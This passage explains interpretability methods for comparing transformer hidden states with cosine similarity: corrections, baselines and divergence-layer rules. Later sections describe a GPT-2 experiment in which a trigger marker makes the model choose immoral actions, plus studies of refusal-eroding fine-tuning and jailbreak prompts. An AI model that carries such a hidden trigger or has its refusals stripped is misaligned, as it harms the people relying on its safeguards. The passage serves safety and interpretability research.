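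In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026), Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs of vectors in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. At the layer they examined, capturing 98 percent of the variance around the mean takes 3,477 principal components (the directions along which the data vary most) in OPT-6.7B but only two in Qwen3-8B. Centring would therefore probably be enough for OPT, but in Qwen the centred cosine would still depend almost entirely on two directions. For this reason, the paper reports average cosine alongside IsoScore, a measure of how evenly the vectors use all the available dimensions.

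Standardising goes further than centring by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ over the reference set:

h′ᵢ = (hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, so no single one can dominate. Timkey and van Schijndel tested the effect on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardising brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in every layer except the early ones of BERT. Centring alone also helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied too much. After correction, the last layers matched human judgments about as well as the middle ones, so the apparent loss of word meaning that earlier studies had reported in late layers came largely from the measurement. However, standardising also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, and these may contain mostly noise.

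A related option is to replace each vector's values with their ranks, so that a value of 50 counts only as the largest. This needs no reference set, and it improved agreement with the ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. However, it discards the size of every coordinate, not only the few large ones.

Instead of rescaling coordinates, one can remove the leading principal components p₁, …, p_K after centring:

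h′ = (h − μ) − Σₖ (pₖ · (h − μ)) pₖ

Removing whole directions can handle dominant directions that don't line up with single coordinates. The number of directions to remove, K, is a free choice. A common rule is to remove one for every hundred coordinates, which gives seven in GPT-2. But after removing seven, the cosine similarities in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa agreed poorly with the human ratings, and removing only one worked better in RoBERTa.

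The greater danger is that a removed direction contains the difference under study. Holmström and colleagues found that over a long run of layers in Qwen3-8B, a linear probe on the leading components identified the language of a text no better than chance, while a probe on everything else was right 96 to 99 percent of the time. Removing the leading components would therefore make a curve for English and French pairs more sensitive. But if the property being studied causes much of the variance, removing them would erase the difference and produce a falsely high curve.

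Whitening rescales along every direction at once:

h′ = C^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here C is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. After whitening, the reference data have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. With 4,096 coordinates, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate, and it has no inverse unless there are more reference inputs than coordinates. The usual workaround is to invert C only along the directions that the data cover. With 1,000 reference prompts, every pair of them then has a cosine of exactly −1/999, whatever the prompts contain. Adding a small constant to the variances prevents this but makes the curve depend on the constant. Whitening, like standardising, also amplifies directions with little variance.

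### Applying the model's own normalisation

All these corrections depend on statistics the researcher chooses. The model also does its own rescaling, since each block receives a normalised copy of the stream. For a model with RMSNorm, the cosine of two such copies is cos(g × a, g × b), because only the learned vector g can change a direction. If g is 0.1 at the coordinate with the value 50 and 1 everywhere else, the large value shrinks to 5 and the cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.2. This cosine compares the inputs the next block receives, and computing it requires no reference set.

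This correction has limits too. Attention and the MLP have separate gains, so there are two curves, and either can jump between layers just because g changes. LayerNorm also adds the vector b to both inputs, which usually raises their similarity. A shared mean largely remains, since nothing subtracts it. The correction also doesn't account for which directions the block's weight matrices then amplify. At tokens with massive activations, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that normalisation produces nearly constant vectors with few sizeable coordinates, so the corrected similarity there stays close to 1. This high value is accurate, because the next block receives almost the same vector for both inputs.

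### Changes introduced by software

The last point of a curve often causes errors, because software may return the final hidden state after the model's last normalisation and all the others unnormalised. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* leaves the last layer out of most of its plots for this reason. In the full version, Pythia's average similarity drops sharply at the last layer, though no block produced the drop. Lawson and colleagues avoided the problem by recording the last vector before the final normalisation. In the speech model studied by Rosina Fernandez and colleagues, the largest average value of any coordinate falls from 28,145 in layer 23 to 2 in layer 24, the last. A final normalisation could explain this fall, though the paper does not discuss it.

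For a model with RMSNorm, you can divide the last stored vector by the final g, coordinate by coordinate. If the root mean square of the result is 1 for every prompt, the software has already normalised the vector.

A library could also change a model's weights on loading in a way that preserves its predictions but alters its hidden states. If the model uses LayerNorm, for example, the library can subtract the component along (1, 1, …, 1) from everything the blocks write to the stream without changing any prediction, because LayerNorm removes that component anyway. This subtraction can still change the cosine between two streams.

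Jeong compared two common tools, the interpretability library TransformerLens and Hugging Face's own software, on Llama 3.2 3B at layer 11. The resulting vectors had a cosine of 0.999998, so the tools agree closely there. But Llama uses RMSNorm, where the rewriting just described would change the predictions, so this result is little evidence about GPT-2 or Pythia, which use LayerNorm. The test is worth repeating for each new model. The two tools also index layers differently. Hugging Face stores the input embedding at index 0, so the output of block N is at index N + 1, and overlooking this shifts every divergence layer by one.

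### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids comparing individual vectors. It takes a whole set of inputs, represents them in two ways, and measures whether inputs that are close together in one representation are also close together in the other. The two representations might be the English and French versions of the same sentences, or the same sentences at two layers. Let X and Y be tables with one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version is

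CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

CKA ignores rotations and constant shifts, which makes it a poor substitute for a similarity curve. If every prompt about Japan differed from its partner about France by the same vector, CKA would be 1, even though that vector is the kind of difference a matched-pair study is meant to detect. If a layer rotated the representations of all the French sentences by 90 degrees relative to the English ones, CKA would again be 1, but the cosine between partners could be 0.

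CKA also needs many inputs. With only two, centring leaves each table with one vector and its negative, so CKA is always 1. For unrelated random tables with p coordinates and n inputs, CKA is about p/(p + n). With 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.98 for 100 inputs and 0.80 for 1,000. Real hidden states spread less evenly over their coordinates, which reduces this bias, but a CKA value from a few dozen prompts still means very little.

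Holmström and colleagues computed CKA between languages from 1,012 parallel sentences. All 21 models scored between 0.58 and 0.73, including the OPT models, whose training text was almost entirely English. The scores were nearly unrelated to how well the models transferred a task learned in English to other languages (a rank correlation of 0.14). They say the shared direction of the hidden states inflated CKA. That explanation is doubtful as it stands, because CKA subtracts the mean before comparing the hidden states. The narrow range could come from a few high-variance directions, which centring does not remove, or from the modest number of sentences.

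## How should the inputs be matched, and what should their curve be compared with?

Centring and rescaling cannot correct for a badly chosen pair of prompts. If two prompts differ in topic, length and final word, their similarity curve mixes the effects of all three. To isolate one difference, the researcher has to match the prompts in every other respect and compare their curve with those of baseline pairs that lack that difference.

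### Building the pair

The simplest pair of inputs differs by one word, as in the prompts about France and Japan. The inputs stay aligned only if both words take up the same number of tokens. A tokenizer may keep "Japan" whole but split "Kazakhstan" into several pieces, which moves every later word to a new position. Printing both token sequences shows whether they agree everywhere except at the swap. Two country names also have incidental differences, such as their spelling and how often they occur in training text. Averaging over many different swaps keeps any one of these differences from dominating the result.

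The two inputs can also differ in a longer passage inside a fixed template, such as a question between a standard opening and closing phrase. Because the ending is shared, the curve at the last token starts at 1, as it did for France and Japan. The two questions should have the same number of tokens. If that isn't practical, the researcher can sort the pairs by difference in length and check whether the curve depends on that difference.

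Adding an instruction to one prompt makes it longer than the other. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every embedding, so the unchanged words after the instruction start from different vectors. With rotary encoding, attention depends on the distance between tokens. An instruction at the start leaves the distances among later words unchanged, while one in the middle increases the distance between the words before it and the words after it. In both kinds of model, attention also spreads its weights over more positions. The usual remedy is to give the other prompt an equally long instruction that is irrelevant to the task. For example, "Answer in one short sentence" could be paired with "Answer in the space below", provided they have the same number of tokens.

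Paraphrases and translations keep the meaning but change the wording, so researchers use them to test whether the vectors become similar. A low starting value is unsurprising because most of the tokens differ. For an English sentence and its French translation, the natural comparison is the same English sentence paired with an unrelated French one. Without that comparison, the researcher can't rule out that high similarity comes from anisotropy alone.

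### Choosing the position

A 50-token prompt has 50 vectors at each layer, one per token. Because of causal attention, the vector at "bank" in "She sat on the bank of the river" cannot reflect "river", which comes later. To test whether a model separates the meanings of an ambiguous word at that word, the clue has to come before it, as in "By the river, she sat on the bank".

Most comparisons use the last token, where the output is usually read. However, the model may distinguish the inputs at an earlier position many layers before attention copies that distinction to the last token. If the similarity curve at the last token falls at layer 15, the model may have already separated the inputs in layer 3 at an earlier token.

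Averaging the vectors of all tokens avoids choosing a position, but it dilutes local differences. Suppose the vectors at 50 positions are equally long and at right angles to one another. If one is replaced by a vector of the same length at right angles to all 50, the averages before and after still have a cosine of 0.98. Averaging can also hide differences between groups of tokens. *Beyond Logits* (2026) compares clean and noisy versions of 100 inputs in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text. The mean similarity was 0.71 at text tokens and 0.62 at image tokens.

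*LinguaMap* acknowledges that averaging hides divergence at individual tokens, but argues that matching the tokens of two languages often adds noise. Another option is to end both prompts with the same neutral token, such as a colon, and compare the vectors there. This gives one position that corresponds across languages, although it shows only what attention has carried to that position.

### Averaging over many pairs

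There are two common ways to combine many prompts into one curve, and their results can differ greatly. One is to compute the cosine for each pair and then average the cosines. The other is to average the vectors in each group and then compute one cosine between the two means.

Suppose each vector is the sum of a group part with length 1, which all prompts in the group share, and an individual part with length 2, at right angles to everything else. Let the two group parts have a cosine of 0.9. In unmatched groups, every prompt has its own individual part. In matched pairs, the two members share theirs. With n prompts per group, the cosine of the group means is

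unmatched groups: 0.9 / (1 + 4/n)

matched pairs: (0.9 + 4/n) / (1 + 4/n)

| Prompts per group | Unmatched groups | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The average of the individual cosines stays at the value in the first row, however many pairs there are. In unmatched groups, the cosine of the means rises from 0.18 towards 0.90 as individual variation averages out. A paper that reported only the 0.90 could make readers think that prompts from the two groups have nearly the same representation, when two typical prompts are close to unrelated. In matched pairs, the cosine of the means falls because averaging removes content that the two members of each pair shared.

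Both summaries are valid. The cosine of the means describes how the groups differ on average, and the average cosine describes how much two individual inputs differ. But curves from two studies aren't comparable if they were computed in different ways, or if they use group means from groups of very different sizes. The average cosine for unmatched groups can also fall with depth even when the group parts don't change. For example, it would drop from 0.18 to 0.09 if a later layer lengthened the individual parts from 2 to 3.

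Averages of cosines also hide the spread. An average of 0.8 could mean that all pairs are near 0.8, or that half are at 1.0 and half at 0.6. Plotting a few percentiles with the average distinguishes these cases.

### Five baselines

The same curve can look like strong or weak evidence of divergence depending on the baseline.

| Baseline pairs | What a gap from this baseline indicates |
|---|---|
| Random pairs of prompts | The matched pair is more alike than unrelated text |
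| Pairs within one condition | The two conditions differ by more than the usual variation within them |
| Unrelated prompts with the same final token | The similarity goes beyond what a shared last word produces |
| Matched pairs with an edit that should not matter | The change under study moves the vectors further than a change of similar size |
| The same input run twice | The vectors differ by more than rounding error |

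Ethayarajh subtracted the similarity of random pairs to correct for anisotropy, but this baseline is a poor test for divergence in a closely matched pair. Two prompts that share all but one word will usually stay more similar than random text in every layer, so their curve may never reach the baseline even if the model processes them very differently.

For studies that compare two kinds of input, such as ordinary and malicious queries, pairs within one condition are a suitable baseline, and each condition needs its own curve. Suppose prompts in condition A have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, and those in condition B, which are more varied, only 0.4. The average similarity between A and B then cannot exceed about 0.57, even if the two conditions have the same average direction. This looks like a gap of 0.23 when compared with A alone, but the gap is only 0.03 when compared with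 0.6, the average of the two within-condition similarities.

For most matched pairs, the strictest comparison is with an edit that should not matter but has the same size and position as the edit under study. To find where a model registers negation, a researcher could change "The door is now open" to "The door is not open". The baseline pair would change "now" to "still", which replaces the same word but leaves the door open. Scott and colleagues used a related control, comparing the same word in two sentences with reordered words.

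### Prompts with the same final token

In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) measured how much a shared final token matters. They collected 2,000 passages per model, 40 for each of 50 frequent final tokens. For their main measurement, they took each passage's vector at each layer and counted how many of 39 other passages had a final-layer vector closer to it in direction than the passage's own final-layer vector was. Similarity curves instead compare two passages' vectors at the same layer, but the control for the final token applies to them too.

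After the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36 percent of the passages with the same final token were closer, compared with 6 percent of those with a different final token. In Gemma-7B the figures were 25 and 6 percent. Early vectors therefore contain a lot of information about the current token, which makes unrelated passages look alike if they end in the same word. If both members of a matched pair end in "is", the random pairs in the baseline should also end in "is".

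### Does cosine similarity react too strongly to formatting?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that minor formatting changes make cosine similarity unstable. They ran 450 questions from XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated refusals, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, once with question marks and once without. At each layer, they averaged the similarity between the final-token vectors of different questions. Across the layers, this average fell from 1.0 to 0.6 with question marks and rose from 0.0 to 0.6 without them.

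The shared final token probably explains most of this result. When every prompt ends in a question mark, the final position starts from the same embedding, so the curve has to begin at 1. Without the question mark, the prompts end in various words whose embeddings have little in common. The experiment compared different questions within each version, not a question with its own unpunctuated form. It therefore shows that the choice of final token determines the early part of the curve. The common end value of 0.6 suggests that this effect fades with depth.

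The objection still partly applies, because punctuation and spacing could move the vectors of a matched pair. A formatting baseline measures the size of this effect. The researcher pairs each question with a version that differs only in formatting, ends both with the same tokens so that the vectors are read at corresponding positions, and plots their similarity curve. If the difference under study lowers similarity by 0.10 and the formatting edit lowers it by 0.08, little of the drop is specific to that difference. If the formatting edit lowers it by only 0.001, formatting is not a serious concern for that comparison.

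Liu, Zhou and colleagues propose replacing cosine similarity with FlowLens, which joins the vectors of all layers and projects them onto their leading principal components. The projections of the two versions of the questions had a correlation above 0.98 on the first component. This stability is useful only if the method still responds to the differences a researcher wants to find, and a measure that barely responds to a change of final token may miss those too. Because hidden-state vectors get much longer with depth, the first component may also mostly reflect the layer number.

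### A control for an added marker

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) shows how a good control can make a very small difference in cosine meaningful. Ramjee trained GPT-2 to reason in continuous thoughts, feeding its hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing out its reasoning in words. The training data were short social scenarios, some of which began with artificial marker tokens. Scenarios with only the arming marker had selfish reasoning but still ended in a moral action. A control marker on its own changed neither the reasoning nor the action. With both markers, the trained model chose the immoral action in 88 percent of 1,000 test scenarios.

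Ramjee then compared the vectors at six reasoning steps with those from prompts without a marker:

| Added marker | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Arming | 0.9952 | 0.9961 | 0.9970 | 0.9978 | 0.9985 | 0.9991 |

A cosine of 0.9952 looks like a difference only when compared with the control marker's, which stays at 0.9998 or above even though that marker also lengthens the prompt by one token and shifts every later position. If the vectors have equal lengths, the difference between them is about seven times as long for the arming marker as for the control marker at step 1, and about three times as long at step 6. The curve runs over reasoning steps, not layers, so it cannot identify a divergence layer, but the same kind of control would work for a curve over layers.

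The control is limited because the model learned in training that the control marker has no effect by itself. A new marker might have moved the vectors further. A stricter test would directly compare prompts containing the arming marker with prompts containing the control marker, since they have the same length.

In the same study, averaging across steps also made the arming marker harder to detect. A linear probe distinguished prompts with the marker from prompts without it in 89 percent of cases at the first step, but in only 69 percent when given the average of all six steps. The size of this effect is less clear than its direction, because the paper gives conflicting accuracies for the later steps, with both 58 and 74 percent reported for step 6.

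### Running the same input twice

Two runs of the same prompt should have a cosine of exactly 1, but often they don't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Graphics processors may use a different order when the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) changes.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect in three models at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, changing the batch size moved the vector at the last prompt token by a median of 1.3 percent of its length in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0 percent in Qwen3-8B and 0.5 percent in Gemma-3-4B. A 1.3 percent shift corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9999. Using float16, a 16-bit format with finer precision, reduced the shift about eightfold in Llama and Qwen. In 32-bit precision, almost all of the vectors in those two models were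 identical to the last bit.

This noise is negligible for most similarity curves, but it matters for values very close to 1. In bfloat16 it would be about as large as the effect of Ramjee's control marker. The noise was also somewhat larger in deep layers than after the third layer, so the baseline needs a separate value at each layer. The noise can also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the probability of the top token in bfloat16 typically varied by a few tenths of a percentage point between configurations.

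Small rounding differences become large when the model generates text. Khatri found that changing the batch size in bfloat16 altered the first generated token for 2.1 percent of prompts, and that by the twentieth token a quarter of the runs had produced different tokens. Once the tokens differ, the two runs process different inputs, so comparing them no longer measures rounding alone.

This distinction matters for a much larger divergence, which Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) report in *The Illusion of Equivalence*. They ran three models in float16 with and without a KV cache, which stores earlier attention results so the model need not recompute them. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but one step into generation, the cosine between the two runs after the first layer was 0.49 in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.015 in Mistral-7B. In 32-bit precision no generated token changed, so they attribute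 the divergence to float16 rounding.

Rounding may have started the divergence, but it probably does not explain the size of these values. Chodavarapu and Xu also report that the hidden states were identical at the end of the prompt and that most runs already differed at the first generated token, so the models were probably processing different tokens at the next step. Khatri's measurements fit this explanation. Where two runs had different tokens, the distance between their vectors after the third layer was about equal to the vectors' length, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5. Identical states should have produced the same first token when the model always picks the most probable one, so the two methods may have differed in more than rounding.

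A rounding baseline should therefore use fixed text rather than text the model generates. The researcher runs each prompt twice under the conditions of the main experiment, including its variation in batch size, and plots the cosine similarity between the two runs at every layer. If both members of every pair run in 32-bit precision at the same batch size, this baseline will be very close to 1.

### A rule for naming a divergence layer

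In a pair with one swapped word, the curve at the last token usually leaves 1 in the first layer. Defining the divergence layer as the first point below 1 would thus give nearly the same answer for every pair. A more useful rule includes a baseline and a minimum gap:

1. Before looking at the results, choose the position, the similarity measure, the baseline and the smallest gap that will count, called the margin.
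2. At each layer, subtract the similarity of each matched pair from that of its baseline pair, and average these gaps.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the average gap by bootstrapping. This means drawing pairs at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, recomputing the average, and repeating the process about 1,000 times.
4. Name the first layer where the lower end of the interval is above the margin, provided this also holds at the next recorded layer.
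5. Repeat the analysis on held-out pairs, which played no part in any of the choices, and report both results.

Without a margin, the layer at which the inputs appear to diverge depends on the number of pairs. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.05, a 95 percent interval extends about 0.02 on either side of the average with 25 pairs, but only 0.001 with 10,000. A gap of 0.005 would count as a divergence in the large study but not in the small one, so the divergence would tend to appear at an earlier layer in the large study.

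If 200 pairs come from ten templates, the researcher should resample templates rather than individual pairs, because pairs from one template tend to give similar results. The 1,024 passages in Mudarisov and colleagues' main sample came from only 333 to 361 documents, so they resampled source documents.

Testing many layers also raises the chance of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of layers, so each of 33 layers needs an interval of about 99.85 percent. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers give similar values. Mudarisov and colleagues did not correct their layer-by-layer tests. When they excluded comparisons within the same document, the straight-line distances hardly changed, but the first layer to pass their significance threshold moved by a few layers where the early effects were small. It is therefore worth recording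 the named layer in every bootstrap sample. If it ranges from 6 to 14, the paper should report that range instead of a single layer.

Inserting a difference at a known layer can test the rule for finding where two inputs diverge. *Hard or Just Unreached?*, for example, replaced the original vector with a random one at layer 26, so the rule should return layer 26. Inserting progressively smaller differences would show the smallest difference the rule can detect and how many layers late it detects each one.

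### An invented example with two answers

In this example with invented numbers, researchers record the residual stream at every second layer of a model, at the last token of 200 pairs. The matched pairs change "now" to "not". One baseline runs the same prompt twice, and the other changes "now" to "still". The margin is 0.02, and every interval, corrected for the number of layers, extends 0.006 on either side of the average gap.

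| Layer | "now" and "not" | Same prompt twice | Gap | "now" and "still" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.991 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.965 | 1.000 | **0.035** | 0.968 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.060 | 0.950 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.935 | **0.030** |
| 12 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

The divergence layer is 6 when the baseline is repeated runs (the lower end of the interval there is 0.029) and 10 when it is the harmless edit (lower end 0.024). If random pairs averaged a similarity of 0.60 throughout, the matched pairs would stay above them in every layer shown, and a researcher who used only that baseline would report no divergence.

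By layer 6, the changed word affects the last token's vector enough to pass the margin, but "still" has almost the same effect as "not". "Not" moves the vector clearly further than "still" only from layer 10 onward. A claim about where the model registers negation should therefore rest on layer 10. Even there, the gap could reflect some other difference between the two words, so the study would need several harmless replacements.

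A fixed margin corresponds to different angles at different baselines. A drop of 0.02 is a change of about 11 degrees from a baseline of 1.00, but little more than 1 degree from a baseline of 0.60. When the baseline changes a lot with depth, the researcher can state the margin as a fraction of the gap between the baseline and the similarity of random pairs at the same layer. If the baseline is 0.95 and random pairs are at 0.60, a margin of 10 percent is 0.035.

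## Does a widening gap show where a model starts to tell two kinds of input apart?

The best-known use of similarity curves is to compare questions that a chat model should answer with questions it should refuse. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that in the early layers, a normal and a malicious question are about as similar as two normal questions, but from the middle layers on they are clearly less similar. They concluded that a small block of middle layers, which they call safety layers, recognises malicious questions. They then tested that block by changing its weights.

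### Normal and malicious questions in four chat models

Li and colleagues put every question into the same template, which opens with a description of the task and closes with the heading "Response:". The last token therefore came from the template, so its vector before the first layer was the same for every question. They ran 100 normal and 100 malicious questions through the model and stored the vector at the last position after each layer. They then drew 500 random pairs of each type: two normal questions, two malicious questions, and one normal question with one malicious question.

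These are not matched pairs, because the two questions differ in topic, wording and often length. The normal–normal pairs serve as the baseline for how far apart two different questions usually are. Li and colleagues measured the distance from this baseline in degrees instead of cosine:

angular gap = average of [angle(normal, malicious) − angle(normal, another normal)]

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, the gap was close to zero in the first layers, widened quickly in the middle and then levelled off. The paper marks these points on its graphs but doesn't list the layers. The starting ranges for its later search suggest that the gap opened at about layer 7 in Llama-3, 9 in Llama-2, 8 in gemma and 11 in Phi-3, counting the first layer as 0. In Llama-3, the starting range ended at layer 12, where the gap had levelled off. Switching to each model's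 default chat template hardly changed these layers.

Li and colleagues also plotted the base versions of the two Llama models and gemma. A base model has not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Phi-3 had no public base version. None of the three base models had a noticeable gap at any layer. The researchers take this to mean that base models cannot distinguish normal from malicious questions, and that safety training creates the layers that distinguish them.

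### From the curve to a range of layers

Li and colleagues considered the curve too imprecise to locate the safety layers. Cosine similarity reduces two vectors with thousands of coordinates to a single number, and an average over many pairs shows only a general tendency. The researchers used the curve to choose a starting range, then refined that range with an intervention.

The intervention multiplies the weights of a block of layers by a constant, which strengthens or weakens the block's influence on the output. Multiplying layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3 by 1.2 reduced the number of malicious questions the model was inclined to answer from 29 to 9. Scaling layers 6 to 12 also reduced it to 9, so this count doesn't show whether layer 6 belongs to the block.

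They needed a more sensitive measure, and chose the number of harmless questions the model refused. They wrote 721 questions that contain a dangerous-sounding verb but ask for nothing harmful. They first moved the end of the block to find the most refusals, then kept that end and moved the start. In Llama-2, which refused 169 of the questions without scaling, a factor of 1.15 gave these counts:

| Moving the end | Refusals | Moving the start | Refusals |
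|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 9–12 | 187 | Layers 8–14 | 263 |
| Layers 9–13 | 227 | Layers 7–14 | 268 |
| Layers 9–14 | **237** | Layers 6–14 | **297** |
| Layers 9–15 | 218 | Layers 5–14 | 189 |
| Layers 9–16 | 219 | Layers 4–14 | 202 |

The search selected layers 6 to 14, a block that begins three layers before the gap seemed to open. In Phi-3, the search selected the same block, layers 11 to 15, with two different scaling factors. Scaling that block by 0.8 gave the fewest refusals, 149 instead of 270, and scaling it by 1.2 gave the most, 368. The final ranges were layers 6 to 12 for Llama-3 and 6 to 11 for gemma.

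These counts measure how strongly a block promotes refusal, not how well it separates harmful from harmless questions. When Llama-2 goes from refusing 169 harmless questions to 297, it has become worse at telling the two apart. A layer that only strengthens refusals, using a distinction earlier layers already made, would pass this test.

The published counts also cover only blocks that overlap the range taken from the curve, so a separate block elsewhere in the network could have a larger effect. Scaling can disrupt much more than refusals. At a factor of 1.5, Llama-3 answered "How to kill time?" with repetitive nonsense about smiles, so Li and colleagues kept the factors close to 1.

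### Freezing the layers during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when none of the examples is harmful. They tested whether keeping the weights of the safety layers fixed would prevent this.

They used three datasets. One contained ordinary conversations. In another, every answer began with "Sure, the answer is:". The third mixed ordinary conversations with ones where a trigger in the instruction led to that opening. After fine-tuning, they measured the percentage of 520 malicious questions that each model was willing to answer. For the dataset where every answer began with "Sure", the results were:

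| | Llama-3 | Llama-2 | gemma | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| No layers frozen | 42.7% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 87.7% |
| Safety layers frozen | 6.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| All earlier layers frozen | 65.8% | 71.0% | 57.9% | 65.6% |
| All later layers frozen | 33.7% | 50.6% | 44.4% | 58.7% |

Averaged over the four models, the percentage rose by 2.8 points with the safety layers frozen and by 58.0 points with nothing frozen. The increases were 3.5 and 25.5 points for ordinary conversations, and 4.4 and 57.9 points for the mixed dataset.

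Freezing other layers as a control rules out the simplest objection, that freezing any part of a model would protect it by limiting how much fine-tuning can change it. In Llama-3, freezing the 19 layers after the block protected the model far less than freezing the seven layers inside it. Freezing the layers before the block left three of the four models more likely to answer malicious questions than freezing nothing.

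The protection weakens when the new data contain malicious examples. With 50 malicious examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama-2 answered 7.9 percent of the malicious questions when its safety layers were frozen and 26.0 percent when they were not. With 200 added, the figures were 68.3 and 93.5 percent.

This is good evidence that refusals depend on the middle layers. The exact boundaries are less certain, because the control did not include a block of the same size shifted a few layers up or down. The experiment also measured only whether the models answered. A fine-tuned model that answers a malicious question may still represent it differently from a normal question, so the results do not locate the layer where that difference first appears.

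Li and colleagues also copied layers 16 to 31 of the Llama-3 chat model into its base version and asked the combined model 100 malicious questions. The average quality of the answers rose from 1.88 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, but the model still did not refuse, so the late chat layers cannot produce refusals on their own. When they instead copied the first half, which includes the safety layers, the average score was 2.03. They do not report how many questions that version refused, which would have shown whether the safety layers are enough to make a base model refuse.

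### How two classes can be separable without a visible gap

Two classes can be almost perfectly separable even when their average cosines are nearly the same. The lack of a gap in the base models' curves therefore doesn't show that these models cannot distinguish the questions.

Suppose each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and is the sum of three parts. A shared part of length 10 is the same for every question. An individual part, also of length 10, points in a random direction. A class part of length k points one way for normal questions and the opposite way for malicious ones. Ignoring small chance overlaps between the parts, the average cosines are

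normal–normal: (100 + k²) / (200 + k²)

normal–malicious: (100 − k²) / (200 + k²)

A linear classifier can measure each vector along the class direction alone instead of comparing whole vectors. The individual part is spread over all 4,096 coordinates, so it contributes only about 10/√4096, or 0.16, along that direction. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses exactly that direction.

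| Length of class part, k | Normal–normal | Normal–malicious | Gap in cosine | Gap in angle | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.0025 | 0.2° | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.493 | 0.010 | 0.7° | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.471 | 0.039 | 2.6° | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 14.3° | almost 100% |

In the first row, the two curves would look the same on any ordinary graph, but the classifier gets fewer than one question in a thousand wrong. In practice, a classifier has to estimate the class direction from examples. Using the difference between the two class means from 350 labelled questions would still give an accuracy above 98 percent.

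The rows could also be successive layers of one model. The gap grows with the square of k, so if the class part lengthens steadily, the gap stays small at first and then widens quickly. This widening reflects growth in a difference that already separates the two kinds of input almost perfectly in the first row, but someone looking at the graph would probably conclude that the distinction starts in the third or fourth.

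Another possible explanation for the lack of a gap in the base models is that safety training may have enlarged an existing difference between normal and malicious questions until it made up a substantial part of the last token's vector. The chat models would then show a gap and the base models would not, even if both could tell the questions apart from the start.

### Classifiers trained on early layers

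Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, tested directly whether early hidden states contain this information. They trained two simple classifiers, a linear probe and a neural network with 100 neurons, on the vector at the last position after every layer. They used 500 randomly selected questions and held back 30 percent for testing. The models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, came from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon families.

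Both classifiers did little better than guessing on the embeddings. Accuracy approached 80 percent after the first layer and passed 95 percent within a few more layers. The base models gave about the same results as the chat models.

Li and colleagues also studied two of these chat models, so the layers can be roughly compared. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues had the classifiers sort questions into normal, malicious and jailbreak prompts, which are malicious requests rewritten to get past a model's refusals. After layer 3, the linear classifier was right 98.4 percent of the time in Llama-2-7b-chat and 99.6 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In Li and colleagues' curves, the gap seems to open later, at about layer 9 in the first model and layer 7 in the second. This is the same order as in the worked example, though the exact number of layers in between means little because the two studies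 used different questions.

Zhou and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that models learn ethical concepts before safety training. The classifiers may have picked up differences in style, vocabulary or length, because the malicious questions came from three existing test collections, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. A stricter test would use pairs such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?", and would include topics left out of the classifiers' training data.

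This weakness does not mean a flat angular gap can establish that a base model's hidden states contain no distinction between the two kinds of question. Li and colleagues' normal and malicious questions also come from different sources, and a model that tells them apart by style alone still distinguishes them.

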